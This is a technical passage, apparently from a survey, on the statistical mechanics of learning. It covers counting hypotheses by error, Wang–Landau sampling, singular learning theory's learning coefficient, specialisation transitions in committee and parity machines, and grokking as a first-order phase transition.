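| 100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The full histogram was about as good as cross-validation, and clearly better at 30 examples. The version that used only 1,000 random hypotheses was worse at 40 and 50 examples.

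### When the class is too large to list

Most useful classes contain too many hypotheses to test one by one, but some have a structure that makes counting easy. A decision tree with n leaves divides the inputs into n groups and gives each group one of two labels, so one tree shape yields 2ⁿ hypotheses. Suppose that five positive examples and one negative one fall into the first leaf. Labelling this leaf positive makes one mistake, and labelling it negative makes five. If the second leaf holds two positive and four negative examples, labelling it positive makes four mistakes, and labelling it negative makes two. The four combinations make 3, 5, 7 and 9 mistakes. A program can add one leaf at a time and keep only the number of labellings that give each total number of mistakes. With 100 leaves and m training examples, it covers about 10³⁰ hypotheses but stores at most m + 1 counts.

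Scheffer used the same method to classify Reuters news articles by topic, with 9,430 articles for training and 3,472 for testing. The hypotheses were lists of rules that test for pairs of words, and the candidate classes differed in the minimum number of articles a rule had to cover. Assessing one class took about two minutes, compared with two to three hours for a single training run.

Averaged over ten topics, the predicted error ranged from 0.052 to 0.060 and the measured error from 0.019 to 0.030. The prediction was too high by about 0.03, but the bias was nearly constant. The predicted error was lowest when the minimum was set at 30 articles, and the measured error when it was set at 20. Scheffer attributes the bias to the assumption that hypotheses err independently. Similar hypotheses tend to have misleadingly low training error on the same samples, so a large class gives fewer independent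 chances of a misleadingly low error than the formula assumes.

Neural networks lack this structure, and Scheffer's analysis did not cover them. For classes too large to enumerate, Langford and McAllester suggested estimating the counts by Monte Carlo sampling, but they proved no bound for estimated counts. Drawing hypotheses at random can fail badly. Scheffer describes a class with one perfect hypothesis and an enormous number that are always wrong. A random sample will almost certainly miss the perfect one, and the predicted error is then 1, although a learner that searches the whole class reaches zero. Random draws measure the entropy curve well at error levels with many hypotheses, but they can miss the rare low-error hypotheses that learning depends on.

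### A random walk that counts rare networks

Physicists have the same difficulty with rare states of matter. Fugao Wang and David Landau addressed it in 2001 with Wang–Landau sampling, which makes a random walk less likely to return to levels it has visited often. The method estimates the density of states, g(L), the number of network settings at each level L of error or loss (or their volume, if the weights are continuous). The entropy is ln g(L).

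1. Divide the range of L into bins. Since the counts are unknown, set g = 1 in every bin, and start from random weights.
2. Propose a small random change to the weights. Accept it with probability g(old level)/g(new level), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Whether or not the program accepts the change, multiply g at the current level by a factor f, initially about 2.7, and add one to a separate tally of visits to that level.
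4. When the tally is roughly the same for all levels, reset it to zero, replace f by its square root, and continue. Stop when f is practically 1.

The program visits each level in proportion to the true count divided by the current estimate. If the estimate for a level is too low, the walk goes there too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Large values of f give a rough curve quickly, and smaller ones refine it. The method gives only the ratios between the counts at different levels, so a known total is used to set the overall scale.

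The binary perceptron shows why this reaches rare networks. Suppose it has 100 weights, the level is the number of wrong ones, and the estimates are already correct. With ten wrong weights, a random flip spoils another with probability 90%. There are 90/11 times as many perceptrons with eleven wrong weights as with ten, so the program accepts such a flip with probability 11/90 and moves from ten to eleven with probability 11%. With eleven wrong weights, a random flip corrects one with probability 11%, and the program always accepts it. Steps between the two levels are therefore equally likely in either direction, and the walk drifts freely over the whole range. Independent random draws would produce a perceptron with ten or fewer wrong weights about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

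The method depends on having hypotheses at intermediate error levels. Scheffer's class has none to lead the walk to the perfect hypothesis, so finding it would still take about as long as a random search. In networks with many separate groups of solutions, the walk can reach a level through one group and miss the others. It may then appear to visit the levels equally often even though the estimate is wrong.

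### The entropy curve of a very small network

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, measured such curves for networks that compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits. The smallest network that succeeds has two inputs, two hidden units and one output between 0 and 1, with nine adjustable parameters. They also studied networks with one hidden unit and with up to 18. The loss L is the mean squared difference between the output and the correct answer over all four possible inputs. Simple random sampling was sufficient for networks this small, and they confirmed the results by combining Wang–Landau sampling with a related method, multicanonical sampling.

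The entropy curve has its highest peak near L = 0.5 and lower peaks near 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, with deep dips between them. Most of the volume belongs to networks whose outputs are close to 0 or 1, so each of the four inputs adds either almost 0 or almost 0.25 to the loss. There is one way to get all four inputs right, but there are four ways to get one wrong and six ways to get two wrong. With a single hidden unit, the peak at zero is missing because no such network computes XOR. Small networks have additional minor peaks, which disappear as the number of hidden units increases.

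Dips like these indicate first-order transitions, in which the dominant loss jumps from one peak to the next as the temperature falls. Yang and colleagues suggest that the dips slow down training, and that larger networks learn more easily because the minor peaks disappear.

Their own training runs give limited support to this. With two hidden units and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss stayed near 0.25 for about 70,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. The network with 18 hidden units showed no obvious advantage at this stage and converged faster only later. The long plateau also has little to do with the entropy peak at the same loss. Training began with very small weights, which make the output about 0.5 for every input and so also give a loss of 0.25. Networks that confidently answer three inputs correctly therefore have the same loss as networks that give no definite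 answer to any.

### What training loss reveals about generalisation

The XOR experiment can't test generalisation, because its training set contains every possible input. On larger problems, the density of states in training loss determines the average training loss of the Gibbs ensemble at every temperature and shows which losses the ensemble skips. Generalisation is harder to infer from the density of states, because settings with equal training loss can differ on new inputs.

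Langford and McAllester's theorem gives the extent to which the training counts constrain the generalisation error. It requires a finite class, predictions that are counted as either right or wrong, and enough examples for the size of the class. With four examples, the window w is wider than the range of possible errors. In a very large class, even a long sample may not be enough. Among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses that guess at random, on average one fits 1,000 examples perfectly. The histogram shows a single hypothesis at zero training error whether that hypothesis fits by chance or is the true rule.

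Counts at zero training error can still give the learning curve of a setting drawn at random from those that fit the training sample. As in exhaustive learning, one divides the share of settings that fit the sample and one more example by the share that fit the sample. The counts must be accurate, and new counts are needed as the sample grows.

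## Continuous weights: volume in place of a count

When a network's weights are real numbers, an error level usually contains infinitely many hypotheses, so they cannot be counted. Haussler and colleagues replaced the infinite class with a finite cover, and Langford and McAllester relied on the fact that computers store each weight in a limited number of bits. Sumio Watanabe kept the weights continuous and measured volumes. In singular learning theory, Watanabe measures the share of weight space that performs within a given tolerance of the best setting, and derives the end of the learning curve from how fast this share shrinks as the tolerance is reduced.

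The theory applies to models that assign a probability to each possible answer. The loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105. Let L(w) be the expected loss of the weights w on a new example, and L₀ its lowest possible value. In this theory, ε is the excess loss, L(w) − L₀, and n is the number of examples.

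### How the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the share of weight space with an excess loss below ε, measured with the prior distribution over the weights. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ [ln(1/ε)]^(q−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number q is the multiplicity. Apart from smaller terms, the entropy ln V(ε) is therefore λ ln ε. The spherical perceptron's entropy also has this form near zero error.

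In the simplest case, the loss has a single minimum and rises quadratically from it in every direction. With d weights, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call such a model regular. Neural networks are usually singular, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For instance, if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into that unit can change without affecting the output.

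Four loss functions of two weights, each weight between −1 and 1, show the difference. The first and last come from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023).

| Excess loss | λ | Share of settings below 10⁻⁴ | Share of settings below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 19% | 2.0% |

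Making the standard 10,000 times stricter divides the volume by 10,000 in the first row, by 100 in the second and by about 10 in the last. The third row has a multiplicity of 2, which adds a logarithm to its volume, so the volume shrinks by a factor of 55 instead of 100.

To find λ in general, Watanabe uses a theorem, proved by Hironaka in 1964, that guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the excess loss locally a product of powers. If a coordinate u enters the loss as u^a and the volume element as u^h, it gives the number (h + 1)/a. The smallest of these numbers is λ, and q is the number of coordinates that give this value. In the last row of the table, the powers 2 and 4 give 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. For the bowl in the first row, polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the area element into r dr, so λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

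The learning coefficient depends on the rule as well as the network, because a simpler rule usually leaves more weights free. It also depends on the prior. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics that is zero at singular points, makes λ at least d/2.

### Free energy and generalisation error

The Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs ensemble at β = 1, with the total loss on the n training examples in place of the number of mistakes. Suppose for the moment that the training loss equals the expected loss. The settings with excess loss near ε then contribute about

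exp{−[nL₀ + nε − λ ln ε]}

to the partition function. The bracket is again an energy minus an entropy, this time for the whole network instead of per weight. It is smallest at ε = λ/n, and its value there is

F = nL₀ + λ ln n + terms that do not depend on n.

On a real sample, the training loss fluctuates around the expected loss. Watanabe proved that these fluctuations leave the λ ln n term unchanged once nL₀ is replaced by n times the training loss of the best setting. The proof requires the mean square of the loss difference between a setting and the best one to be at most a constant times the excess loss, a condition much like the Bernstein condition. This always holds when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It can fail when a singular model cannot do so, and the free energy may then behave differently.

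As in exhaustive learning, dividing the partition function for n + 1 examples by the one for n gives the probability of the next correct answer, here for predictions averaged over the posterior. The expected loss on that answer is therefore the average increase in the free energy:

L₀ + λ ln[(n + 1)/n] ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

This is a quenched average, so it describes a typical training sample.

A regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500, and its excess loss after 10,000 examples is about 0.05. A singular model with the same number of weights and λ = 50 would reach 0.005. These figures are for predictions averaged over the posterior. A single setting of the weights drawn from the posterior does worse. For a regular model that can represent the rule, Watanabe's formulas give an average excess loss of d/n for a single draw, twice that of the averaged prediction.

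### A simple region against an exact one

In a singular model, different regions of weight space can have different learning coefficients. Each region has its own free energy, nL + λ ln n, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient. As *Patterning* (2026) points out, λ determines which of two regions with equal loss the posterior favours, and the region with the smaller λ has the lower free energy. Which region it favours depends on n when the losses differ.

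Suppose a simple region has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while an exact region has no excess loss and λ = 50. The table leaves out nL₀, which is the same for both regions.

| Examples n | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, exact region | Excess loss of predictions, simple region | Excess loss of predictions, exact region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 345 | 0.0150 | 0.0500 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 | 0.0105 | 0.0050 |
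| 48,600 | 540 | 540 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| 80,000 | 856 | 564 | 0.0101 | 0.0006 |

The regions balance at n ≈ 48,600, where 0.01n = 45 ln n. Near this point the excess loss falls from about 0.010 to 0.001. The odds go from ten to one in favour of the simple region to ten to one against it over about 500 examples, or 1% of the sample.

The exact region would give better predictions from n = 4,500, where 45/n falls below 0.01, but the simple region keeps most of the posterior for another 44,000 examples. This is because the free energy sums the losses on successive examples, and the exact region accumulated large losses at the start. Watanabe makes the general point that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation loss.

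### A fixed network and a growing sample

The crossing resembles the jump in the binary perceptron, but the sample size enters differently. In the perceptron, energy and entropy both grow in proportion to N. Here the network is fixed, and the energy of an imperfect region grows as n while the entropy terms grow only as ln n. An exact region therefore eventually outweighs any region with excess loss, however small the imperfect region's λ. The change is steep around a certain number of examples but never truly discontinuous.

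Keeping the term −λ ln λ, which the formula drops, connects the two limits. The minimum of nε − λ ln ε is λ ln(n/λ) + λ, and for a fixed network the −λ ln λ part is constant. If λ instead grows in proportion to the number of weights N, that part varies with N, so using λ ln n alone would be a mistake. The term λ ln(n/λ) then becomes N times a function of n/N, as in the thermodynamic limit.

Even for a fixed network, the dropped constants can matter at realistic sample sizes. In the two-region example, a difference of 100 between the two regions' constants would move the crossing from 48,600 to about 37,400 or 59,500, depending on which region has the larger constant.

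*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an essay in Liam Carroll's introductory sequence *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, contains a smaller example that can be checked by numerical integration. The model has a single weight w between −2 and 2 and an excess loss of (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. Both w = −1 and w = 1 have zero excess loss, but the loss is flatter around w = 1, where λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2, and that region has more of the posterior at every sample size. Carroll then raised the loss at w = 1 by 0.1. The flatter region still had more of the posterior up to n ≈ 17, after which the region around w = −1 had more.

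The leading terms of the free energy do not predict this crossing, because 0.1n is larger than ¼ ln n for every n. Including the width of each region gives a crossing near n = 18. The essay concedes that the formulas are inadequate at small n, but argues that they identify the feature of the loss function that governs learning in the long run. This is correct, but it leaves open how many examples are needed before that feature governs learning.

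### Transitions in small networks

Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, looked for such transitions in the posterior of small networks by varying the rule instead of the sample size. The hidden units were ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. In one experiment, the teacher and the student each had two hidden units. Carroll rotated the teacher's two weight vectors towards each other until, at an angle of 1.57 radians (a right angle), one unit could replace both.

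At each angle, a Monte Carlo program drew four sets of 20,000 samples from the posterior. The student switched to using a single unit at an angle of about 1.26, even though one unit still could not reproduce the teacher exactly. In the free-energy formula, a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of parameters needed, here from nine with two active units to five with one. This explains why the student switched to fewer units, but the formula does not give the angle, which comes from the simulation. The prior, centred on zero weights, may also have favoured the student with one active unit.

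A second experiment, with three units, showed the limits of the explanation. Two arrangements of the weights reproduced the teacher exactly, but the posterior put much more probability on one of them. Carroll suspected that the two had the same λ and differed only in finer geometry that the leading terms do not capture. Strictly, λ is not defined for ReLU networks because their loss has kinks, but Watanabe has proved a bound on their free energy in terms of the size of the smallest network that can represent the rule.

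A sceptical reader of the sequence asked whether such an elaborate theory made any concrete predictions about network design or performance. Carroll answered that it predicts why certain phase transitions happen in two-layer ReLU networks, and called this a starting point for work on deeper ones. According to the sequence's similarly cautious introduction, Watanabe's core theorems are proven, but their meaning for modern deep learning is still speculative.

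### Learning capacity

This caution is needed mainly because the theorems describe a posterior, whereas training produces one setting of the weights. Carroll assumes that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds roughly the regions that the posterior favours, and lists proving this as a key open problem. The number of examples also differs from training time, so a crossing in n does not by itself explain a sudden change during a training run.

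Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, avoided part of the problem by measuring trained networks. If U(n) is the average test loss after training on n examples, they define the learning capacity as

C(n) = −n² dU/dn.

If the test loss follows L₀ + λ/n, the learning capacity equals λ. For example, if the test loss falls from 0.20 to 0.15 as n grows from 10,000 to 20,000, the capacity is about 1,000. Lau and colleagues describe the learning capacity as a finite-sample version of λ.

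For each type of network, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, one for each combination of four resampled datasets, five ways of holding out test data and five random starting points. They then fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and took its slope. In total, they report on about 35,000 networks.

At the largest sample size, the capacity of many networks was only about 2% of the number of weights, compared with 50% in a regular model. The capacity typically rose with n along an S-shaped curve. On small samples, different architectures trained on the same data had the same capacity. On large samples, the capacity of most networks levelled off, which implies that the test loss falls as 1/n, but two architectures had not reached this stage. The curve Chen and colleagues fitted has plateaus at both ends by construction, although they report similar results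 with a more flexible polynomial.

At a given sample size, networks with a lower capacity generally had a lower test loss on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but the relation was poor on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text). Some correlation is expected because the capacity is calculated from the same curve of test losses. A more independent check compared the capacity with an effective dimension calculated from the curvature of the training loss. The rank correlation was 0.99 for a fully connected network, but 0.2 and not statistically significant for a small convolutional network.

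### Estimating λ from a single network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ around one trained setting w*, without training further networks. They draw random settings near w* from a Gibbs ensemble with inverse temperature β, and add a penalty for moving away from w*. By the same minimisation as before, the average excess loss of these settings is about λ/(nβ). The estimate is therefore

nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*).

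Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average increase in loss of 0.05 gives λ ≈ 230. To draw the samples, they take gradient steps on small batches of data and add random noise to each step.

The estimates agreed well with the exact values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks have many layers but compute only linear functions, and they are among the few whose exact λ is known. For most others, λ is very hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, after an earlier formula turned out to be far from the known value in some cases.

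Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet18, a standard image network. They had no true values of λ for it, so they compared estimates between networks. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had a training loss near zero.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models came from Pythia, an open family with copies saved throughout training. If the volume of good settings around w* is large, coarsely rounding the weights should not move them out of it. The number of bits needed per weight should then be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated increase in loss.

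For each saved copy, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). The fit is close, but it does not confirm the formula in detail. The formula makes the logarithm of the number of levels, not the number itself, proportional to λ. It also assumes the limit of small ε, and an increase of 0.5 is far from that limit because it divides the typical probability of the correct next word or word fragment by 1.65. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of λ are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

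In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a reason for this sensitivity by studying 144 components of a billion-weight Pythia model at 154 points in training. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of w*. A penalty strong enough to keep the sampler in that neighbourhood dominated the result, leaving almost no information about the loss. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a local λ always requires a choice of neighbourhood size.

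Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and compared each estimate with the value expected from the curvature of the loss alone. For a purely quadratic loss, each direction adds about one half to the estimate if its curvature is well above a threshold, and almost nothing if it is well below. The threshold depends on the temperature and the size of the neighbourhood. An estimate of λ can therefore largely reflect the number of steep directions, which researchers could get from the curvature without singular learning theory.

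They tested whether such measurements reflect what a component does, using a task where the model has to close nested brackets. From one saved copy to the next, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much the predictions depended on that component (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model.

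## Multi-layer networks: sudden drops from 1992 to 2026

If two hidden units swap all their weights, the network's output stays the same. This symmetry gives a student with several hidden units two ways to resemble its teacher. All its units can do roughly the same thing, which captures only the teacher's broad tendency, or each unit can copy a different unit of the teacher. Students of the second kind are far more accurate but far rarer, so the error can drop suddenly even when the weights are continuous. The change from the first kind to the second is called the specialisation transition.

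### A committee of perceptrons

A committee machine has K hidden perceptrons that all receive the same N inputs. Each outputs +1 or −1, and the machine outputs the majority value. Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, studied a student committee that learns from a teacher committee of the same size. They assumed that K is large, but much smaller than N, and that the teacher's weight vectors are unrelated to one another.

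In an unspecialised student, each hidden unit's weight vector is slightly aligned with the sum of the teacher's weight vectors and otherwise random. The randomness averages out over many votes, so the committee acts like a single perceptron whose weights are that sum. For large K, the correlation between this perceptron's weighted sum of its inputs and the teacher's vote count is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The formula for two perceptrons then gives an error of arccos(√(2/π))/π, or 0.206.

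An unspecialised student only has to learn N numbers, the components of the summed vector. Its error therefore falls to a plateau at 0.206 when the number of examples is proportional to N. To reduce the error further, the student must match the teacher's units one by one. This constrains all NK weights, so the natural load is m/(NK). The student's units can pair up with the teacher's in K! ways, but this adds only a negligible entropy of about (ln K)/N per weight.

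In the high-temperature limit, where α now stands for βm/(NK), the competition fits into one formula. Let Δ be the overlap between each student unit and its partner in the teacher. For continuous weights and large K, the free energy per weight is

f(Δ) = αε(Δ) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²),

where

ε(Δ) = (1/π) arccos √[2/π + (1 − 2/π)h²] and h = (arcsin Δ − Δ)/(π/2 − 1).

The entropy term is the same as for the spherical perceptron, but here the error hardly falls until the units match almost completely.

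| Overlap Δ | Error ε | Entropy lost per weight | Load at which the lower error makes up for the lost entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2057 | 0.14 | 700 |
| 0.9 | 0.188 | 0.83 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 0.126 | 1.96 | 24.4 |
| 0.9975 | 0.092 | 2.65 | 23.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.042 | 4.26 | 26.0 |

The transition occurs at the smallest load in the last column, α ≈ 23.3, where the error drops from 0.206 to about 0.092. The free energy already has a second minimum, in which the units are specialised, from α ≈ 17.4.

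For small Δ, the reduction in error is proportional to Δ⁶, while the loss of entropy is Δ²/2. The entropy loss is therefore larger close to Δ = 0, however many examples there are. This is why Schwarze and Hertz found that the unspecialised state remains metastable at every load beyond the transition, whereas the poor state of the binary perceptron eventually disappears. With binary weights, the specialised state is an exact copy of the teacher, so the error drops to zero.

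### The thresholds at zero temperature

The 1992 calculation for this network used the annealed approximation. Schwarze and Hertz followed up with the replica method in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*. They confirmed the plateau and the jump, but found that the jump occurs at considerably different loads. They also found that the height of the plateau depends on the temperature, which the annealed approximation does not capture.

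*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) gives numbers for zero temperature and proves the replica formula under one technical assumption. For a large committee with continuous weights, the specialised state appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes dominant at 7.65. The annealed formula puts the jump at about 20, so it is much less reliable here than for the binary perceptron, where it was only 16% off.

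The plateau at zero temperature is 0.28 instead of 0.206. A student that must fit every example also has to fit the roughly 20% of labels that the summed perceptron gets wrong. It fits them using features unrelated to the teacher's, which add errors on new inputs. After the jump, the error approaches 1.25/α, which is about 0.0125 at 100 examples per weight.

Aubin and colleagues also studied approximate message passing, the algorithm that fails in the hard phase of the binary perceptron. In a large committee with N inputs and K hidden units, the algorithm stays on the plateau unless the number of examples grows at least as fast as K²N. With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, 7.65 million examples are enough to determine the teacher well, but K²N is 100 million.

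Small committees behave differently. With two hidden units and continuous weights, specialisation sets in continuously at 2.04 examples per input, or 1.02 per weight. With binary weights, the best possible learner jumps to zero error at 1.54 examples per input, while message passing starts to specialise at 1.58 and reaches zero error only at 1.99. The best possible learner can succeed with less than one example per weight only because a committee of two can tie, which gives the label a third value and lets it carry more than one bit.

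Simulations support the plateau more clearly than the jump. Schwarze and Hertz simulated binary committees with 5 and 15 hidden units and 99 inputs. The plateau was at the predicted height, but at low temperatures the simulations got stuck there and missed the transition. They also trained a network of three smooth hidden units 50 times by back-propagation. Some runs stayed on the plateau and others specialised, so the average error declined smoothly. An averaged learning curve can therefore hide sudden drops in the individual runs.

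### Trees and parity machines

Giving each hidden unit its own group of N/K inputs removes the symmetry, because the units are no longer interchangeable. Schwarze and Hertz found that such a tree committee has no transition at any load or temperature if its weights are continuous. With binary weights, it still jumps to zero error, like the binary perceptron. At T = 1 the jump comes at 1.98 examples per weight, and the poor state persists until 3.56. Simulations with nine hidden units and 75 inputs showed this hysteresis. The sudden drop in the fully connected committee with continuous weights therefore comes from the interchangeability of its hidden units.

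The parity machine shows that a tree with continuous weights can still have a transition if it combines its hidden units differently. Its output is the product of the hidden units' signs. If each student unit has overlap R with its partner, the error is

ε = ½{1 − [(2/π) arcsin R]^K}.

If even one unit is unrelated to its partner, the product is right only half the time, however good the other units are. According to Kinzel, a student at zero temperature and below a critical load can fit every training example and still have an error of 50% on new ones. Above that load, the error drops and eventually decreases as 1/α.

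The high-temperature free energy shows how the drop depends on K. The entropy is again ½ ln(1 − R²), so a small overlap lowers it by about R²/2, while the reduction in error is proportional to R^K. With three hidden units, R³ is too small near R = 0 to offset the entropy loss, so the overlap cannot grow gradually from zero. The error jumps from 0.50 to about 0.28 at α ≈ 4.55. With two hidden units, both terms are proportional to R², and learning starts continuously at α = π²/4, or about 2.47.

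Noise affects these transitions less than it affects the jump in the binary perceptron. Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, added noise to the inputs or the final labels of tree networks with continuous weights. Most of the transitions persisted, often at a load that differed only by a constant factor.

Without noise, they give an error that eventually falls as 0.625/α for every such tree, whatever its number of hidden units and its rule for combining them. For the large tree committee, Schwarze and Hertz obtained twice as much, 1.25/α. The difference comes from the order of the limits. With a fixed number of units, ε is eventually proportional to (1 − R)^(1/2), as in a perceptron, so the volume of students with error ε shrinks as ε^N. If K goes to infinity first, ε is proportional to (1 − R)^(1/4), and the volume shrinks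 as ε^(2N). Halving the error then reduces the entropy by twice as much, which doubles the error at each α.

### A continuous transition in soft committees

A soft committee machine outputs the average of its hidden units' activities instead of a majority vote. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (December 2025), Afanah and Rosenow analysed one with ReLU hidden units. The teacher has M hidden units, the student has K, and K can be larger than the number of inputs N. The error is half the mean squared difference between the outputs, and α is again βm/(NK), since the calculation uses the high-temperature limit.

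If M is much smaller than N, the error reaches a plateau and leaves it continuously at α ≈ 2π. For K = M, the part of the free energy that depends on specialisation is, per weight,

−αΔ²/(4π) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²).

For small Δ this is Δ²(½ − α/4π). The sign changes at α = 2π, where specialisation starts to grow from zero. Above this value, Δ² = 1 − 2π/α. By α = 8 the error has fallen only from 0.091 to 0.074.

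The difference from the majority-vote committee comes from the shape of the hidden units' response. A ReLU's output has a quadratic part, so even a slight match between individual units reduces the error in proportion to Δ². The sign function is odd, so its first contribution after the linear part is cubic.

| Network, high-temperature limit | Reduction in error for a small overlap | Transition |
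|---|---|---|
| Large committee, sign units | ∝ Δ⁶ | jump |
| Parity machine, three units | ∝ R³ | jump |
| Parity machine, two units | ∝ R² | continuous |
| Soft committee, ReLU units | ∝ Δ² | continuous |

The transition stays at 2π for both narrow and ultra-wide students, but the plateau gets lower as the student gets wider. In Afanah and Rosenow's formula, its height is about 0.045(1 + M/K), where M is the number of teacher units and K the number of student units. The height is 0.136 for a student half as wide as the teacher, 0.091 for equal widths and 0.045 for a student with far more units. At equal widths, half of the height comes from the teacher's nonlinear part, which the student has not learned, and half from the student's unrelated nonlinear part. Averaging over more student units removes only the student's contribution.

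Afanah and Rosenow also report that the transition disappears if the teacher's width is a finite fraction of N. For M = K = N, they find that the error goes straight to a plateau of about 0.011 and stays there at every load. This result is less secure. Their calculation measures specialisation by the sum of a student unit's squared overlaps with all the teacher's units. If the teacher has N perpendicular weight vectors, this sum is 1 for any student unit, aligned or random, so it cannot be used to detect a transition. Their separate calculation for large loads gives an error of 1/(2α) at every width, which is below 0.011 once α exceeds about 44, so the error must eventually leave the plateau.

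### Networks as wide as their inputs

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) treats such wide networks without assuming high temperature. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so the number of weights grows as N². The number of examples also grows as N². The student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of the teacher's weights, and it predicts with the full posterior, which gives the lowest possible error. Barbier and colleagues combine replicas with integrals over random matrices and describe the resulting formula as an approximation.

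With few examples, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights and does not align its own units with the teacher's. These combinations can capture the linear and quadratic parts of the hidden units' response, but the cubic and higher parts require individual units to match. In the phase with few examples, the error is the same for binary and normally distributed weights.

Specialisation begins when there are enough examples, and how it proceeds depends on the readout weights, which connect the hidden units to the output. A hidden unit with a large readout weight affects the labels more, so the student needs fewer examples to find it. If all readout weights are equal, nearly all units specialise together in one transition. If the weights take several values, there is one transition for each size, starting with the largest. A continuous range of values gives an infinite sequence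 of transitions.

In an older example, a network learns in stages even though every unit has the same influence. Kinzel describes a committee of three binary perceptrons that learns from a single binary perceptron, the teacher. At first all three members resemble the teacher equally, and the error falls gradually. As examples accumulate, one member suddenly matches the teacher exactly, and later a second one does. From then on the third has no overlap with the teacher. Two correct votes decide every output, so the third member can stay random without causing errors, which keeps its entropy at the maximum.

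For the wide networks with equal readout weights, the formula suggests a jump, because the first contribution that depends on matching units is at least cubic in the overlap, as in the parity machine with three units. Barbier and colleagues' training experiments are consistent with this. With binary weights, a Monte Carlo algorithm got stuck in a poor state. With normally distributed weights, Adam (a common form of gradient descent) and another sampling method sometimes found the specialised solution, but the time needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Barbier and colleagues consider the evidence of difficulty inconclusive for some distributions of readout weights. With a continuous range of readout weights, each transition involves only a tiny share of the units, so the overall error could decline without a visible step.

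### Grokking as a first-order transition

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained language-model networks on simple mathematical tasks. Accuracy on new examples stayed poor for a long time, then rose quickly, often long after training accuracy had become perfect. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain grokking by a specialisation transition. In their first model, the teacher computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a smaller cubic function of that sum. The student has one hidden layer of smooth units. Noisy gradient descent trains the student until its weight distribution stops changing, which produces a Gibbs ensemble.

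The order parameter, the quantity that shows which phase the network is in, is the overlap Φ between one hidden unit's weights and the teacher's. Its probability is proportional to exp[−N S(Φ)], where N is the number of inputs. S(Φ) is the entropy cost of the overlap minus the reduction in training loss that such a unit brings. For K hidden units, the balance depends on a single combination,

u = m²σ_a²/(σ⁴NK),

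where σ² is the variance of the training noise and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the only lowest point of S is at Φ = 0, for a cubic part of strength −0.3. At that value, two more appear near Φ = ±1.

With 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples, this corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes and noise levels. The transition near σ² = 0.18 became sharper in larger networks, as the theory predicts. Since u depends on m/σ², doubling the noise variance would double the number of examples at the transition. A standard infinitely wide network, whose hidden features do not adapt to the data, would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

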